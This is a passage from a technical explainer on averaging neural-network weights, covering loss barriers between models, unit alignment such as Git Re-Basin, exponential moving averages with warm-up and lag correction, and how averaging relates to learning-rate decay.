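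The barrier is also the largest of nine dips, one for each mixture, so chance alone produces a larger value than it would in a single comparison. A dip smaller than about three standard errors is therefore weak evidence of a real barrier. On a small held-out set, however, a dip below that threshold may still reflect a barrier large enough to cancel the gain from averaging.

Both loss and accuracy are worth recording, because a lower loss does not always come with higher accuracy. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, where they mixed the weights of pairs of text classifiers.

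They also propose a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0. The barrier between the two ends is zero, because the middle has a lower loss than either of them. But the middle is 0.3 worse than the points on both sides of it, so the convexity gap is 0.3. Here the plain average would lower the loss by 0.1 compared with either end, while a mixture at λ = 0.25 would lower it by 0.4. Calculating the gap takes no further evaluations, since it uses the same eleven results.

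With more than two models, testing every pair is not quite enough. Juneja and colleagues show examples where the loss is higher in the middle of the triangle formed by three models in weight space than along its edges. Anyone averaging several models should therefore also evaluate the average of all of them.

Even with a barrier of zero, a mixture can be worse than the better of the two models, just as it can with a convex loss.

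### How much training two models must share

Frankle and colleagues measured how long a network must train before two copies of it, trained separately from then on, end up in the same region. They trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different random data orders and image distortions. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two final sets of weights. For each k they averaged nine comparisons, from three random starts, and treated the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line.

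With k = 0, the copies share their random starting weights but no training. Only LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, stayed connected in that case. For the other networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The copies start with identical units in identical positions, so the random differences in the training data must be what drives them apart. Sharing a first stretch of training prevents this:

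| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed | Share of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | none | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To test this, Frankle and colleagues reset the learning rate to its starting value at the split and then trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs.

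These figures are for test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 needed longer, and Inception-v3 did not become connected at any of the splitting points tried. The 2-point allowance is generous for someone who wants to average models. In the CLIP experiments of Wortsman and colleagues (2022), the soup of models chosen by held-out accuracy beat the best single model by only 0.65 points, so two models can count as connected by this standard even when the barrier between them is large enough to cancel such a gain.

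Pretraining can replace the shared first stretch of training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick drawings of everyday objects. Each of the four tasks had 50,000 training images. Some networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights. The networks had no batch normalisation, so outdated statistics cannot explain the results.

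Pairs of fine-tuned networks generally had no barrier between them, and some weighted averages of the two performed slightly better than either network. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers. Starting both networks from the same random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller, which agrees with Frankle and colleagues' result at k = 0.

The fine-tuned networks remained connected even across tasks. Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights of a network fine-tuned on quick drawings with those of one fine-tuned on photographs, then tested the mixtures on clip art, which neither network had seen in fine-tuning. Mixtures near the midpoint were more accurate than either network alone.

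Measuring the distance between two sets of weights takes less computation than measuring a barrier, but distance is a less reliable guide to whether the models can be averaged. On clip art, two networks trained from random weights were 822 units apart, compared with 178 for two fine-tuned ones. On chest X-rays, the distances were 255 and 200. The networks trained from random weights were just over a quarter farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, yet there was still a clear barrier between them.

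Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the best and final checkpoints from the same chest X-ray training run, which had gone on long enough to overfit. They found no barrier between the two checkpoints when the network started from pretrained weights, but a small one when it started from random weights. Checkpoints from one run are usually safe to average after the early phase, but if they are far apart, the test is worth running because it takes little compute.

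### When a shared starting point is not enough

Fine-tuning can still move two copies of a pretrained model into separate basins, which are regions of low loss with a barrier between them. A high learning rate makes this more likely, because the weights take longer steps away from their common start. This fits the finding that soups of CLIP models fall behind ensembles at high learning rates, although both do better at moderate rates. Wortsman and colleagues list separate basins as one reason that adding a model can make a soup worse. Their greedy selection protects against this by keeping a model only if it doesn't lower held-out accuracy.

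Separate basins can appear at ordinary learning rates too. Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned as text classifiers with standard settings. In one task, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. McCoy, Min and Linzen had made the copies for this task by fine-tuning the same pretrained weights 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). All 100 copies had an accuracy near 84% on ordinary MNLI examples, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of these examples on average.

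The copies differed much more on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to catch classifiers that use shortcuts. For instance, a classifier might assume that the second sentence follows from the first if it uses the same words. That works for "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat was scared by the dog", but fails if the second sentence is "The dog was scared by the cat".

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on HANS pairs with shared words and the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but there were barriers between the groups. When they sorted all the copies by convexity gap, two clusters emerged. Models in the smaller cluster relied on which words the sentences shared, regardless of order. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, but they also used a shortcut. They tended to accept the second sentence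 if it was a complete phrase or clause of the first. Classifiers that detected duplicate questions and classifiers that judged whether sentences were grammatical formed clusters in a similar way.

A model's cluster predicted its performance on HANS much better than the sharpness of its minimum did, which is further evidence against using flatness as a general guide to quality. Longer training did not bring the clusters together. In the duplicate-question task, some models near the boundary moved to the larger cluster, but models well inside either cluster became more separated from the other cluster.

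The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, so someone choosing models to average can use the test to detect that two models have learned different strategies, even without a special dataset like HANS. The test doesn't show which strategy is better, but averaging across the two groups would be a mistake either way.

The BERT copies did not start from identical weights, because the random seed set the starting values of the new final layer as well as the order of the data. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two. By contrast, Wortsman and colleagues gave their CLIP models a common final layer, either trained beforehand or derived from CLIP's text component. Using the same starting values for any new layer is a precaution that requires no extra computation, though nobody has shown that it would have made the BERT models suitable for averaging.

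Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026), in *Self-Soupervision*, list the kinds of difference that models can have and still be linearly connected. In every case the models start from the same pretrained weights. They may then differ in:

- the random order or distortion of the training data;
- training settings, such as the learning rate;
- the labelled dataset, or part of a dataset, used for an intermediate stage of training before all the models are fine-tuned on the target task;
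- the reward used in fine-tuning;
- the type of adversarial attack (small changes to an input meant to cause errors) that fine-tuning teaches them to resist.

Fuller and colleagues also tested models whose intermediate stage used unlabelled images and a different learning method for each model. They started with a vision transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images and trained four copies for five more epochs. One copy continued with reconstruction, while the others learned by comparing images or altered versions of the same image. They then gave each copy ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and tested 64 mixtures of the four on eight test sets. The best model was always a mixture, and the worst was always one of the four individual models. The largest gains, about 3 percentage points, were on artificially corrupted images.

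Connectivity can hold in each of the listed cases, but none of them guarantees it. The BERT classifiers fall under the first item because they differed only in random seed, yet many pairs were not connected.

### Aligning networks with separate starts

If two networks differ mainly in the order of their units, reordering the units in one network should remove the barrier. In the two-unit example, swapping the second network's units back makes the two sets of weights identical. Crisostomi traces the general idea to Entezari and colleagues, who conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained by SGD on the same task would be linearly connected after a suitable reordering.

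Git Re-Basin (2022) describes three methods for finding this ordering. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units that respond most alike. For one layer, this is a standard assignment problem that can be solved exactly and quickly. Weight matching pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, so it needs no data. The best order in one layer depends on the order in neighbouring layers, and solving for all layers at once is intractable, so the method improves one layer at a time. The third method searches for the order that minimizes the training loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It works best of the three but requires additional training.

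Reordering units has not been enough for networks of ordinary size. According to Kiss and colleagues, Git Re-Basin eliminated the barrier only in networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Narrower networks may lack a good match for every unit, since reordering can't make two networks learn the same features.

Imperfect matches also weaken the signals. If two paired units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the average of their outputs has only three quarters of that variance, and this reduction accumulates from layer to layer. REPAIR corrects this by rescaling each unit of the mixture so that the mean and standard deviation of its output match the weighted averages of the two original units' values. Crisostomi reports that it greatly improves the mixtures, and Kiss and colleagues say it extended alignment to networks with batch normalisation and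 networks with no normalisation.

Transformers have more symmetries than the order of their units. The attention heads in a layer add up their outputs, so their order doesn't matter either. All the layers also read from and add to a shared vector, the residual stream. With a common form of normalisation, rotating this vector and undoing the rotation inside every layer leaves the model's output unchanged. Reorderings of the vector's entries are only a few of the infinitely many possible rotations, so two transformers can be equivalent even though no reordering would make their weights match.

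In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) took these symmetries into account when aligning small six-layer transformers trained from separate random starts, some on images and some on the text of books. They measured the following loss barriers on test data.

| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
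| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned alignment with rotation eliminated the barrier for the image models but left a barrier of 0.41 for the language models. This is a serious loss of quality because it multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty about the next word, by about 1.5. The method needs training data because it adjusts the alignment to lower the loss of mixtures with λ between 0.4 and 0.6.

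When three or more networks are aligned separately in pairs, converting network A to the order of B, then C, then back to A generally doesn't restore the original A. Crisostomi's method avoids this problem by aligning all the networks to one common ordering before averaging them.

Even where alignment works, averaging separately trained networks does little to improve accuracy. For each of several network widths, Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They aligned the networks in 50 pairs by weight matching and measured accuracy at 25 points on the line between each pair. Accuracy rose slightly near both ends of the line, peaking about a tenth of the way in from each end for the widest networks, and fell towards the middle.

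With λ chosen on the training data, test accuracy rose by an average of 0.05 percentage points for networks four times the usual width, 0.12 points at eight times and 0.18 at sixteen times. Without alignment, the same mixtures were slightly worse than the original networks. Networks of the usual width still had large barriers after alignment, and their peaks were negligible.

Kiss and colleagues also tested whether a small random change to the weights would have the same effect. Moving the widest networks equally far in a random direction left their accuracy unchanged on average. The direction towards another trained network therefore matters, but the mixture does not seem to reproduce that network's answers. When the mixture corrected a mistake made by the nearer network, it agreed with the farther network barely more often than with an unrelated third one. Kiss and colleagues suggest that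 the farther network acts as an informed kind of regularisation, which limits overfitting, but they did not test this explanation.

The gain was larger in less accurate networks. Mixing raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.3% after 60 of the 250 training epochs, but only from 94.9% to 95.2% at the end of training. An ensemble of two fully trained networks reached 95.8%, so an ensemble is the better choice for anyone who has independently trained networks and can run both. For other pairs of models, the peaks are a reason to evaluate the whole line even when the midpoint is poor, because a mixture close to one end may still be an improvement.

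## Keeping a moving average during training

After the early phase of a training run, checkpoints are usually close enough together to average, so the main choice is how far back the average should reach. An exponential moving average (EMA) sets this with a single number, the decay factor β. If β is too small, the average keeps much of the noise in the weights, and if it is too large, the average includes many weights from before the latest progress.

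### The algorithm

The training program keeps two copies of the network's weights: the live weights, which the optimiser changes, and the average. It works as follows:

1. Copy the live weights into the average at the start of the run.
2. Train the live weights as usual for one step, or for a fixed number of steps.
3. Update every number in the average: new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights.
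4. Go back to step 2 and continue from the live weights.
5. Use the average for evaluation and as the finished model.

By default, the average has no effect on the live weights, so it cannot destabilise a run. Some methods do use it in training, for example as a teacher whose predictions the live network learns to match, or as a reference model in reinforcement learning. Morales-Brotons and colleagues tried regularly overwriting the live weights with the average, but this had no benefit because the next noisy updates soon undid the improvement.

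The second copy of the weights takes little memory in a small network, about 90 megabytes for a ResNet-50. For larger models, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, 2025) keep the average in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics processor. They credit DeepSeek with an early version of this method, which copies the weights in the background while training continues.

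The average needs 32-bit precision even if the rest of training uses less. With β = 0.9999, an update moves each number in the average by a ten-thousandth of its distance from the live weight. The 16-bit format common in training stores only two or three significant digits, so rounding would erase most of these changes.

Updating the average after every step is often unnecessary. Morales-Brotons and colleagues updated theirs every 16 steps and found no difference in the results. The decay factor then applies once per update, so a factor of β every T steps has about the same effect as β^(1/T) at every step. They kept five averages at once, with β = 0.968, 0.984, 0.992, 0.996 and 0.998, which with updates every 16 steps give windows of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps. Keeping several averages allows different windows to be compared in a single run.

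### Noise and lag

The half-life of an EMA is the number of updates n it takes for a set of weights' share in the average to halve. Solving βⁿ = ½ gives n = ln 2/(−ln β), or about 0.693/(1 − β). For β = 0.999, the half-life is 693 updates, while the window of about 1/(1 − β) is 1,000 updates.

*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights at each step into two parts. The first is the mean over many hypothetical repeats of the same run with different random batches, which represents real progress. The second is a random deviation specific to one run. Averaging over a longer window reduces the random deviation more, but it also mixes in older means, so the average lags further behind the current mean.

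After a long run, weights that are d updates old have a share of (1 − β)βᵈ in the average. If the random deviations are independent with variance s², the variance of the average is

s² × Σ [(1 − β)βᵈ]² = s² × (1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = s² × (1 − β)/(1 + β)

If the mean moves by the same amount v at every update, the average lags behind it by v times the mean age of the weights, which is

Σ d(1 − β)βᵈ = β/(1 − β)

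For β = 0.99, averaging divides the variance by 199, and the average is 99 updates behind the current mean.

| β | Window (updates) | Half-life (updates) | Lag (updates) | Variance left, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 9 | 1/19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 99 | 1/199 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 999 | 1/1,999 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 9,999 | 1/19,999 |

The best window balances the two errors. Near a minimum, the excess loss is proportional to the squared lag error plus the variance. With a window of n updates, this is roughly v²n² + s²/(2n), which is smallest when

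n³ = s²/(4v²)

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the mean moves by 0.001 per update, the best window is about 63 updates. If the mean moves a tenth as fast, the best window is about 290. An average can therefore cover more updates late in a run, when the weights progress more slowly, as long as the noise has not shrunk in proportion.

The length of the window matters much more than its shape. A plain average of the latest m sets of weights has a variance of s²/m and a lag of (m − 1)/2 updates. Both match the EMA's when m = (1 + β)/(1 − β), so an EMA with β = 0.99 has the same variance and lag as a plain average of 199 sets. Wang and colleagues prove that the lowest variance for a given lag comes from shares that decrease linearly from the newest weights to the oldest. This shape is only slightly better, since at a lag of 99 updates it divides s² by about 224 instead of 199.

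This makes comparisons between types of average easy to misread. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports that a plain average of recent checkpoints gave a lower and steadier validation loss than two EMAs when pretraining a small GPT-2 language model. In the convention used here, the EMAs had β = 0.9 and β = 0.8, so they correspond to plain averages of 19 and 9 checkpoints. Unless the plain average covered a similar number of checkpoints, the difference in loss may be due more to the length of the window than to its shape.

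Wang and colleagues also found that the best balance between noise and lag depends on what happens to the model after training. They pretrained language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, averaged ten late checkpoints, and then rounded the averaged weights to a few bits each to save memory. In tests on the smallest model, lower noise mattered more when they rounded to 2 bits, and a plain average ranked above one that gave older checkpoints linearly smaller shares. At 4 bits, less lag mattered more and the order reversed.

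### Why real steps give a smaller gain

The variance formula is too optimistic for successive training steps, because each step changes the weights only a little and most of the random deviation carries over. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* studies a simple case of this, a quadratic loss with a constant learning rate. At each step, the weight keeps a share a = 1 − ηh of its deviation from the minimum, where η is the learning rate and h the curvature, and receives some new noise. The correlation between two deviations d steps apart is then aᵈ, and the share of the variance left in the average is

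(1 − β)/(1 + β) × (1 + aβ)/(1 − aβ)

For a = 0, this is the formula for independent noise. But if each step removes only 1% of the deviation, so that a = 0.99, an EMA with β = 0.99 halves the variance instead of dividing it by 199, as it would for independent noise. With β = 0.999, the averaging window is ten times as long as the time the weight takes to lose most of a deviation, and the EMA divides the variance by about 11.

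An average therefore removes noise only if its window is much longer than this time, about 1/(ηh) steps. The time is short in directions where the loss is steep and long where it is flat, so the same window can remove nearly all the noise in some directions and very little in others. The correlation also explains why updating the average every 16 steps was enough, since the weights in between contain almost no new information.

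Averaging can remove only noise. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) points out that an EMA does not change the training itself. If a constant learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating around a point some distance from the minimum, the average will generally settle at that point.

### The starting weights and warm-up

An average that begins as a copy of the starting weights still contains a share βᵗ of them after t updates. With β = 0.9999, this share is 37% after 10,000 updates and 0.7% after 50,000. Random starting weights can therefore ruin the average for a large part of a run. Fine-tuning starts from a working model, so the effect is milder, but the starting weights still slow the average's progress.

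One way to reduce the influence of the starting weights is to start the average later, from a copy of the live weights at that point. Another is to start it at zero and divide the result by 1 − βᵗ, the sum of the shares given to the weights averaged so far. The optimiser Adam corrects its running averages of the gradients in the same way. The second method removes the starting weights completely, but other weights from early in the run remain in the average.

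The third cure is to use a smaller β early on. Morales-Brotons and colleagues use a common warm-up rule:

βₜ = min(β, (1 + t)/(10 + t))

While the second term is the smaller one, it determines the whole average, and the chosen β has no effect. The share of the weights from step k in the average at step T is the share they received when they entered, multiplied by every later decay factor:

(1 − βₖ) × βₖ₊₁ × … × β_T = 9/(k + 10) × (k + 2)/(k + 11) × … × (T + 1)/(T + 10)

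Most of the factors cancel, which leaves

9 × (k + 2)(k + 3)…(k + 9) / [(T + 2)(T + 3)…(T + 10)] ≈ 9k⁸/T⁹

The eighth power makes the early steps almost irrelevant. After 100 updates, the starting weights make up about two parts in a trillion of the average. The mean age of the weights in the average is about T/10, and the last tenth of the run so far supplies about 61% of the average. The averaging window therefore grows in proportion to the length of the run.

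The rule switches to the chosen β at t = 9/(1 − β) − 10, which is 8,990 updates for β = 0.999 and 89,990 for β = 0.9999. In a run of 50,000 updates, values of 0.9999 and 0.99999 therefore produce exactly the same average, so comparing them doesn't show which window is better.

### Choosing the window after training

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, use a window that grows throughout the run. Their image generators worked best with long averages, but a very long EMA would have included nearly random weights from the start of training. Longer runs also benefited from longer averages. They therefore give the weights from step k a share proportional to k^γ, which only requires a decay factor that changes with time:

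βₜ = (1 − 1/t)^(γ + 1)

At t = 1 this is zero, so the starting weights drop out of the average immediately. With γ = 8, the shares are 9k⁸/T⁹, the same as under the warm-up rule. Many programs that use the warm-up rule with a large β are therefore computing a power-function average, even though it isn't labeled as one.

Karras and colleagues describe the length of such an average by its relative width, the standard deviation of the contributing steps as a share of the run:

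σ = √(γ + 1) / [(γ + 2)√(γ + 3)]

A width of 10% corresponds to γ ≈ 6.94, and γ = 8 gives a width of about 9%.

They also found a way to choose the width after the run is over:

1. During training, keep two power-function averages, with widths of 5% and 10%.
2. Save both at regular intervals. Karras and colleagues did this every 4,096 steps, or 256 times over their standard run.
3. After training, pick a width. Each saved average is a known weighted sum of the weights along the run, so any combination of saved averages is one too.
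4. Find the combination whose shares are closest to those of the desired average, using least squares.
5. Combine the saved weights with the same coefficients and test the resulting network.

A few dozen saved pairs are enough for an almost exact reconstruction. The method also works with ordinary EMAs, and even with a single average per save, though much less accurately. It can therefore recover averages over other windows from old runs that saved enough copies. Karras and colleagues estimate that some of their comparisons took a GPU-month but would have taken a thousand GPU-years if every window width had needed its own run.

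They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. The best width was 9% for an early version of their network and 13% for the final one. In the early version, different parts of the network worked best with different widths, and changing the width for one group of weights improved the FID from 7.24 to about 6.5 in the best case. In the final version, the parts worked best with the same width, but deviating from it worsened the FID more.

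The best width also depended strongly on guidance, a setting that makes generated images match the requested content more closely. In less thorough tests, the best width was smaller at higher learning rates. A width that worked in one project is therefore only a starting point for the next. For example, the best width in *Exploring Magnitude Preservation and Rotation Modulation in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) was 15%. The training program had not saved an average with that width, and reconstructing it afterwards improved the FID, measured on 10,000 images, by about 0.64.

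### Effects on image classifiers

Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested the EMA without the other techniques that usually accompany it. They trained three types of image classifier using SGD with momentum. They held out a fifth of the training images to choose the settings, including the epoch at which to stop and take the average. They then trained again on all the training images with these settings and measured accuracy on the test set, repeating everything three times.

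The EMA was more accurate than the final live weights in every case. Besides the gains of about one percentage point already described, a Wide ResNet gained 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 gained 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and 1.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) was always within 0.4 points of the EMA, which agrees with the finding that the shape of an average matters little.

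The EMA also gave a large gain on CIFAR-10 when about 40% of the labels were wrong, reaching 86.7% accuracy compared with 77.7% for standard training. On CIFAR-100, it reached 65.2%, which was better than several methods designed for wrong labels, including Co-Teaching (60.3%), but below the best of them (71.1%). Many of these methods train two networks and correct labels during training, while the EMA can be used without knowing how many labels are wrong.

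Averaging made separate training runs agree more often on Tiny-ImageNet, as it had on CIFAR-100. Two averaged runs disagreed on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 29.4% for two ordinary runs. This consistency is useful to anyone who regularly replaces a model in use. The averaged models also had better-calibrated probabilities.

The averaged networks were more useful for other tasks too. Morales-Brotons and colleagues froze each trained network except for its final layer, which they replaced and trained on a different dataset. A network trained on Tiny-ImageNet reached 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without averaging and 57.8% with it. The averaged networks were more accurate in all four combinations of datasets.

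These benefits depend on stopping before the learning rate gets very low, and the best time to stop depends on which measure matters in use. The averaged weights reached their lowest held-out loss before their highest held-out accuracy. Stopping at the lowest loss often gave better transfer to other datasets but lower accuracy. For VGG-16, accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

All these experiments used image classifiers trained with SGD for many epochs, so the large gains with wrong labels may not carry over to language models trained on most of their text only once.

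### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation made the longest windows appear to fail completely at first in these experiments. Morales-Brotons and colleagues kept a moving average of its stored means and standard deviations along with the average of the weights, but these averaged statistics differ from the statistics of the averaged network. The mismatch grows with the length of the window because the networks in a longer window differ more from each other.

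Recomputing the statistics for the averaged network, as is done for SWA, restored its accuracy. Recomputing them also improved accuracy with shorter windows, and once the statistics were correct, very long windows were often the best.

If the averaged network performs much worse as β increases, the batch normalisation statistics should be recomputed before concluding that the window is too long. When a program needs the average throughout training, for example as a teacher, recomputing them may take too much time because it requires repeated passes over the training data, so a shorter window is safer. Networks without batch normalisation, such as most transformers, do not have this problem.

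### When to start and stop

An average of the whole run includes poor early weights, while one that continues too long may include weights that have overfitted. *SWAD* uses the held-out loss to find both limits. It takes a plain average of the weights after every step between a starting point and an end point, which it sets as follows:

- **Start:** the first point at which the held-out loss is the lowest of three consecutive values.
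- **End:** the first point from which six consecutive values are all more than 1.3 times the loss at the start (1.2 times for one dataset).

For example, if the loss at the start is 0.40, averaging ends when six loss values in a row are above 0.52, so temporary jumps do not end it.

In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) tested this method on image collections that contain the same classes in several styles or settings, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all but one of the styles and measured its accuracy on the one left out. Across five collections, average accuracy was 66.9% with averaging and 64.2% when they ran plain training themselves, a gain of about 2.7 percentage points. The gain is 3.6 points when measured against the 63.3% reported for plain training in earlier work, but that work had trained for a third as many steps on the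 largest collection.

They tested the parts of the method separately on two of the collections:

| Version | Accuracy on unseen styles (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83.0 |
| Averaging continues to the end of the run | 82.4 |
| Start and end chosen for the best held-out accuracy | 82.4 |
| Weights collected every 100 steps instead of every step | 82.2 |
| Fixed start and end | 81.7 |
| SWA with a constant learning rate | 81.6 |

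Of the two collections, stopping early helped only on VLCS, where the rule raised accuracy from 77.6% to 78.9%. It made no difference to accuracy on PACS. The rule is therefore best seen as protection for small datasets that a network soon overfits. Choosing the limits by searching for the highest held-out accuracy did worse than the simple rule, probably because the search overfitted the held-out images.

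Cha and colleagues also tried an ordinary EMA on PACS. It raised accuracy on styles seen in training from 96.6% to 97.0% but had no significant effect on unseen styles, where SWAD gained 1.8 points. Averaging can therefore improve accuracy on familiar data without improving it under distribution shift, so the two need separate tests.

### Faster training and slightly better models

Ajroldi and colleagues provide the broadest test of how much training time averaging can save. They used seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying images, making predictions about graphs, translating text and two kinds of speech recognition. Each task has a target score that the benchmark's designers set by carefully tuning four optimisers. Ajroldi and colleagues started from well-tuned runs with NadamW, a variant of Adam, and added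 either an EMA or a plain average of the latest checkpoints (LAWA).

The averages reached the targets in about 78% of the steps that NadamW alone needed. Training on all the tasks took an estimated 636 GPU-hours without averaging, 548 with LAWA and 540 with an EMA. This saving of about 15% is smaller than the saving in steps, presumably because the longest tasks count for more in the total. LAWA also helped when the learning rate was poorly tuned, and it sped up the training of a translation model with Shampoo, a more complex optimiser that was already faster than NadamW.

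When the runs continued to their planned end, averaging improved the best validation scores only a little, with the clearest gain in translation. It helped less at the end of a run than in the middle mostly because the falling learning rate had left much less noise to average out. However, averaging alone did not fully replace this decay in the tests.

Scores improve slowly in the later part of most runs, so a small gain from averaging can be worth many steps. If a score rises by 0.2 points over the last fifth of a run, an average that adds 0.2 points reaches the unaveraged weights' final score with a fifth of the run left. A team can save those steps only if it stops at a target score. If it trains to the end of a fixed schedule, it gets only the small gain in quality.

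The best LAWA window was about 1% of the planned run, though a wide range worked almost as well on some tasks. In a run of 100,000 steps, this is a plain average over the last 1,000 steps, which has about the same noise and lag as an EMA with β = 0.998. The best windows for image generators were much longer, around a tenth of the run. Ajroldi and colleagues looked for the fastest way to reach a target, while the weights were still improving and lag did more harm, whereas Karras and colleagues looked for the best final quality in models with very noisy gradients and a learning rate that never fell to zero.

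For a new type of model, it makes sense to keep at least two averages, one over a short stretch of training and one over a longer stretch. In a run of 100,000 steps, decay rates of β = 0.998 and β = 0.9998 would match plain averages over the last 1% and the last 10% of steps, respectively.

### Correcting the lag

A shorter window reduces lag but adds noise. In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) try to remove the lag while keeping the longer window. They use the distance the weights have travelled to estimate how far behind the average is.

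For example, suppose a single weight is trained without noise, the minimum is at 0, and each step halves the weight's distance to it. Starting at 8, the weight moves to 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5. The average of the first four positions (8, 4, 2 and 1) is 3.75. Over the four steps the weight moves by 7.5, or 1.875 per step. Each step covers half the remaining distance, so the mean distance from the minimum before each step is twice that, or 3.75. Subtracting this distance from the average position gives exactly 0, the minimum.

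For a quadratic loss with curvature h, learning rate η and T steps, the corrected average is

average + (θ_T − θ₀)/(ηhT)

where θ₀ is the starting weight and θ_T the current one. Block and Zhang prove that, in a continuous-time version of this problem with noise, the corrected average has no systematic error and the smallest variance possible for such an estimate.

In real networks, the curvature is unknown and differs in every direction, so the practical method, called BEMA, replaces 1/(ηhT) with a single number αₜ that shrinks during training. It adds αₜ(θₜ − θ₀) to an ordinary EMA. BEMA stores the starting weights as well as the average, so it needs two extra copies of the weights instead of one.

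Block and Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on a large set of example instructions and answers. They tested it on reading comprehension, school mathematics and general knowledge. BEMA reached higher peak scores than either an ordinary EMA or no averaging, and reached them sooner. Two other models also improved, one of them only modestly on these tests. Too strong a correction made the reading-comprehension score collapse, which Block and Zhang attribute to the loss no longer behaving like a quadratic. Using a single αₜ for every direction will also overcorrect where the loss is steep, because the weights there have already converged. The evidence is limited, since the tests used only 64 reading-comprehension questions and 128 mathematics problems.

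Another approach is to mix the average with the final weights:

(1 − α) × final weights + α × average of recent checkpoints

*Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies mixing the final weights of a language model with an average of its checkpoints. Giving the average a weight of α multiplies the lag by α, but brings back much of the noise in the final weights. With independent noise, eight checkpoints and α = ½, the mixture has 0.34 times the variance of a single checkpoint. A plain average of the latest four has only 0.25 times the variance and slightly less lag. Mixing in the final weights is therefore likely to help only if they contain little noise, as they do after the learning rate has decayed. Even the length of the window made very little difference in the paper's experiments. An EMA of late checkpoints was about 0.0011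 better than the final weights, and a much longer SWA-style average was about 0.0008 worse.

In *Training for the Model You Return*, Au and Block (2026) use the EMA to change the training itself. After the optimiser takes its usual step, their method, PACE, pulls each live weight part of the way towards its EMA. The strength of the pull differs between weights and decreases over time. They fine-tuned three language models with 1 to 2 billion weights, and on all three PACE had a lower validation loss than the optimiser AdamW with or without an EMA. Morales-Brotons and colleagues had found no benefit in overwriting the live weights completely, but a partial pull keeps them moving while limiting how far noise can move them. PACE lacks the main safety advantage of an ordinary EMA, because a badly chosen setting can harm the training run as well as the average.

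## Choosing the learning rate when the average is the final model

Averaging removes much of the same noise as learning-rate decay, so a team that plans to release the average can consider a higher final learning rate, or no decay at all. In language-model experiments, averaging usually works almost as well as decay, but researchers disagree about whether it can replace decay completely.

### How an average imitates decay

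Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, derive an exact relation between the two. Call the saved checkpoints θ₀, θ₁, …, θₖ, and let gᵢ be the total update between checkpoint i − 1 and checkpoint i, so that θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ. An average with checkpoint weights c₀ to cₖ, which add up to 1, then equals

c₀θ₀ + c₁θ₁ + … + cₖθₖ = θ₀ − (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ)

where wᵢ = cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₖ. Update i is part of checkpoint i and of every later one, so the average contains it in proportion to the sum of their weights.

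With four equally weighted checkpoints, each c is ¼. The first update is in three of the four checkpoints, so its scale is ¾. The second update's scale is ½ and the third's is ¼. Everything before θ₀ counts in full. A plain average therefore scales the recorded updates as if the learning rate had decayed linearly. If the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, all 1,000 steps between two of them get the same scale, so the imitated learning rate drops once every 1,000 steps instead of falling continuously.

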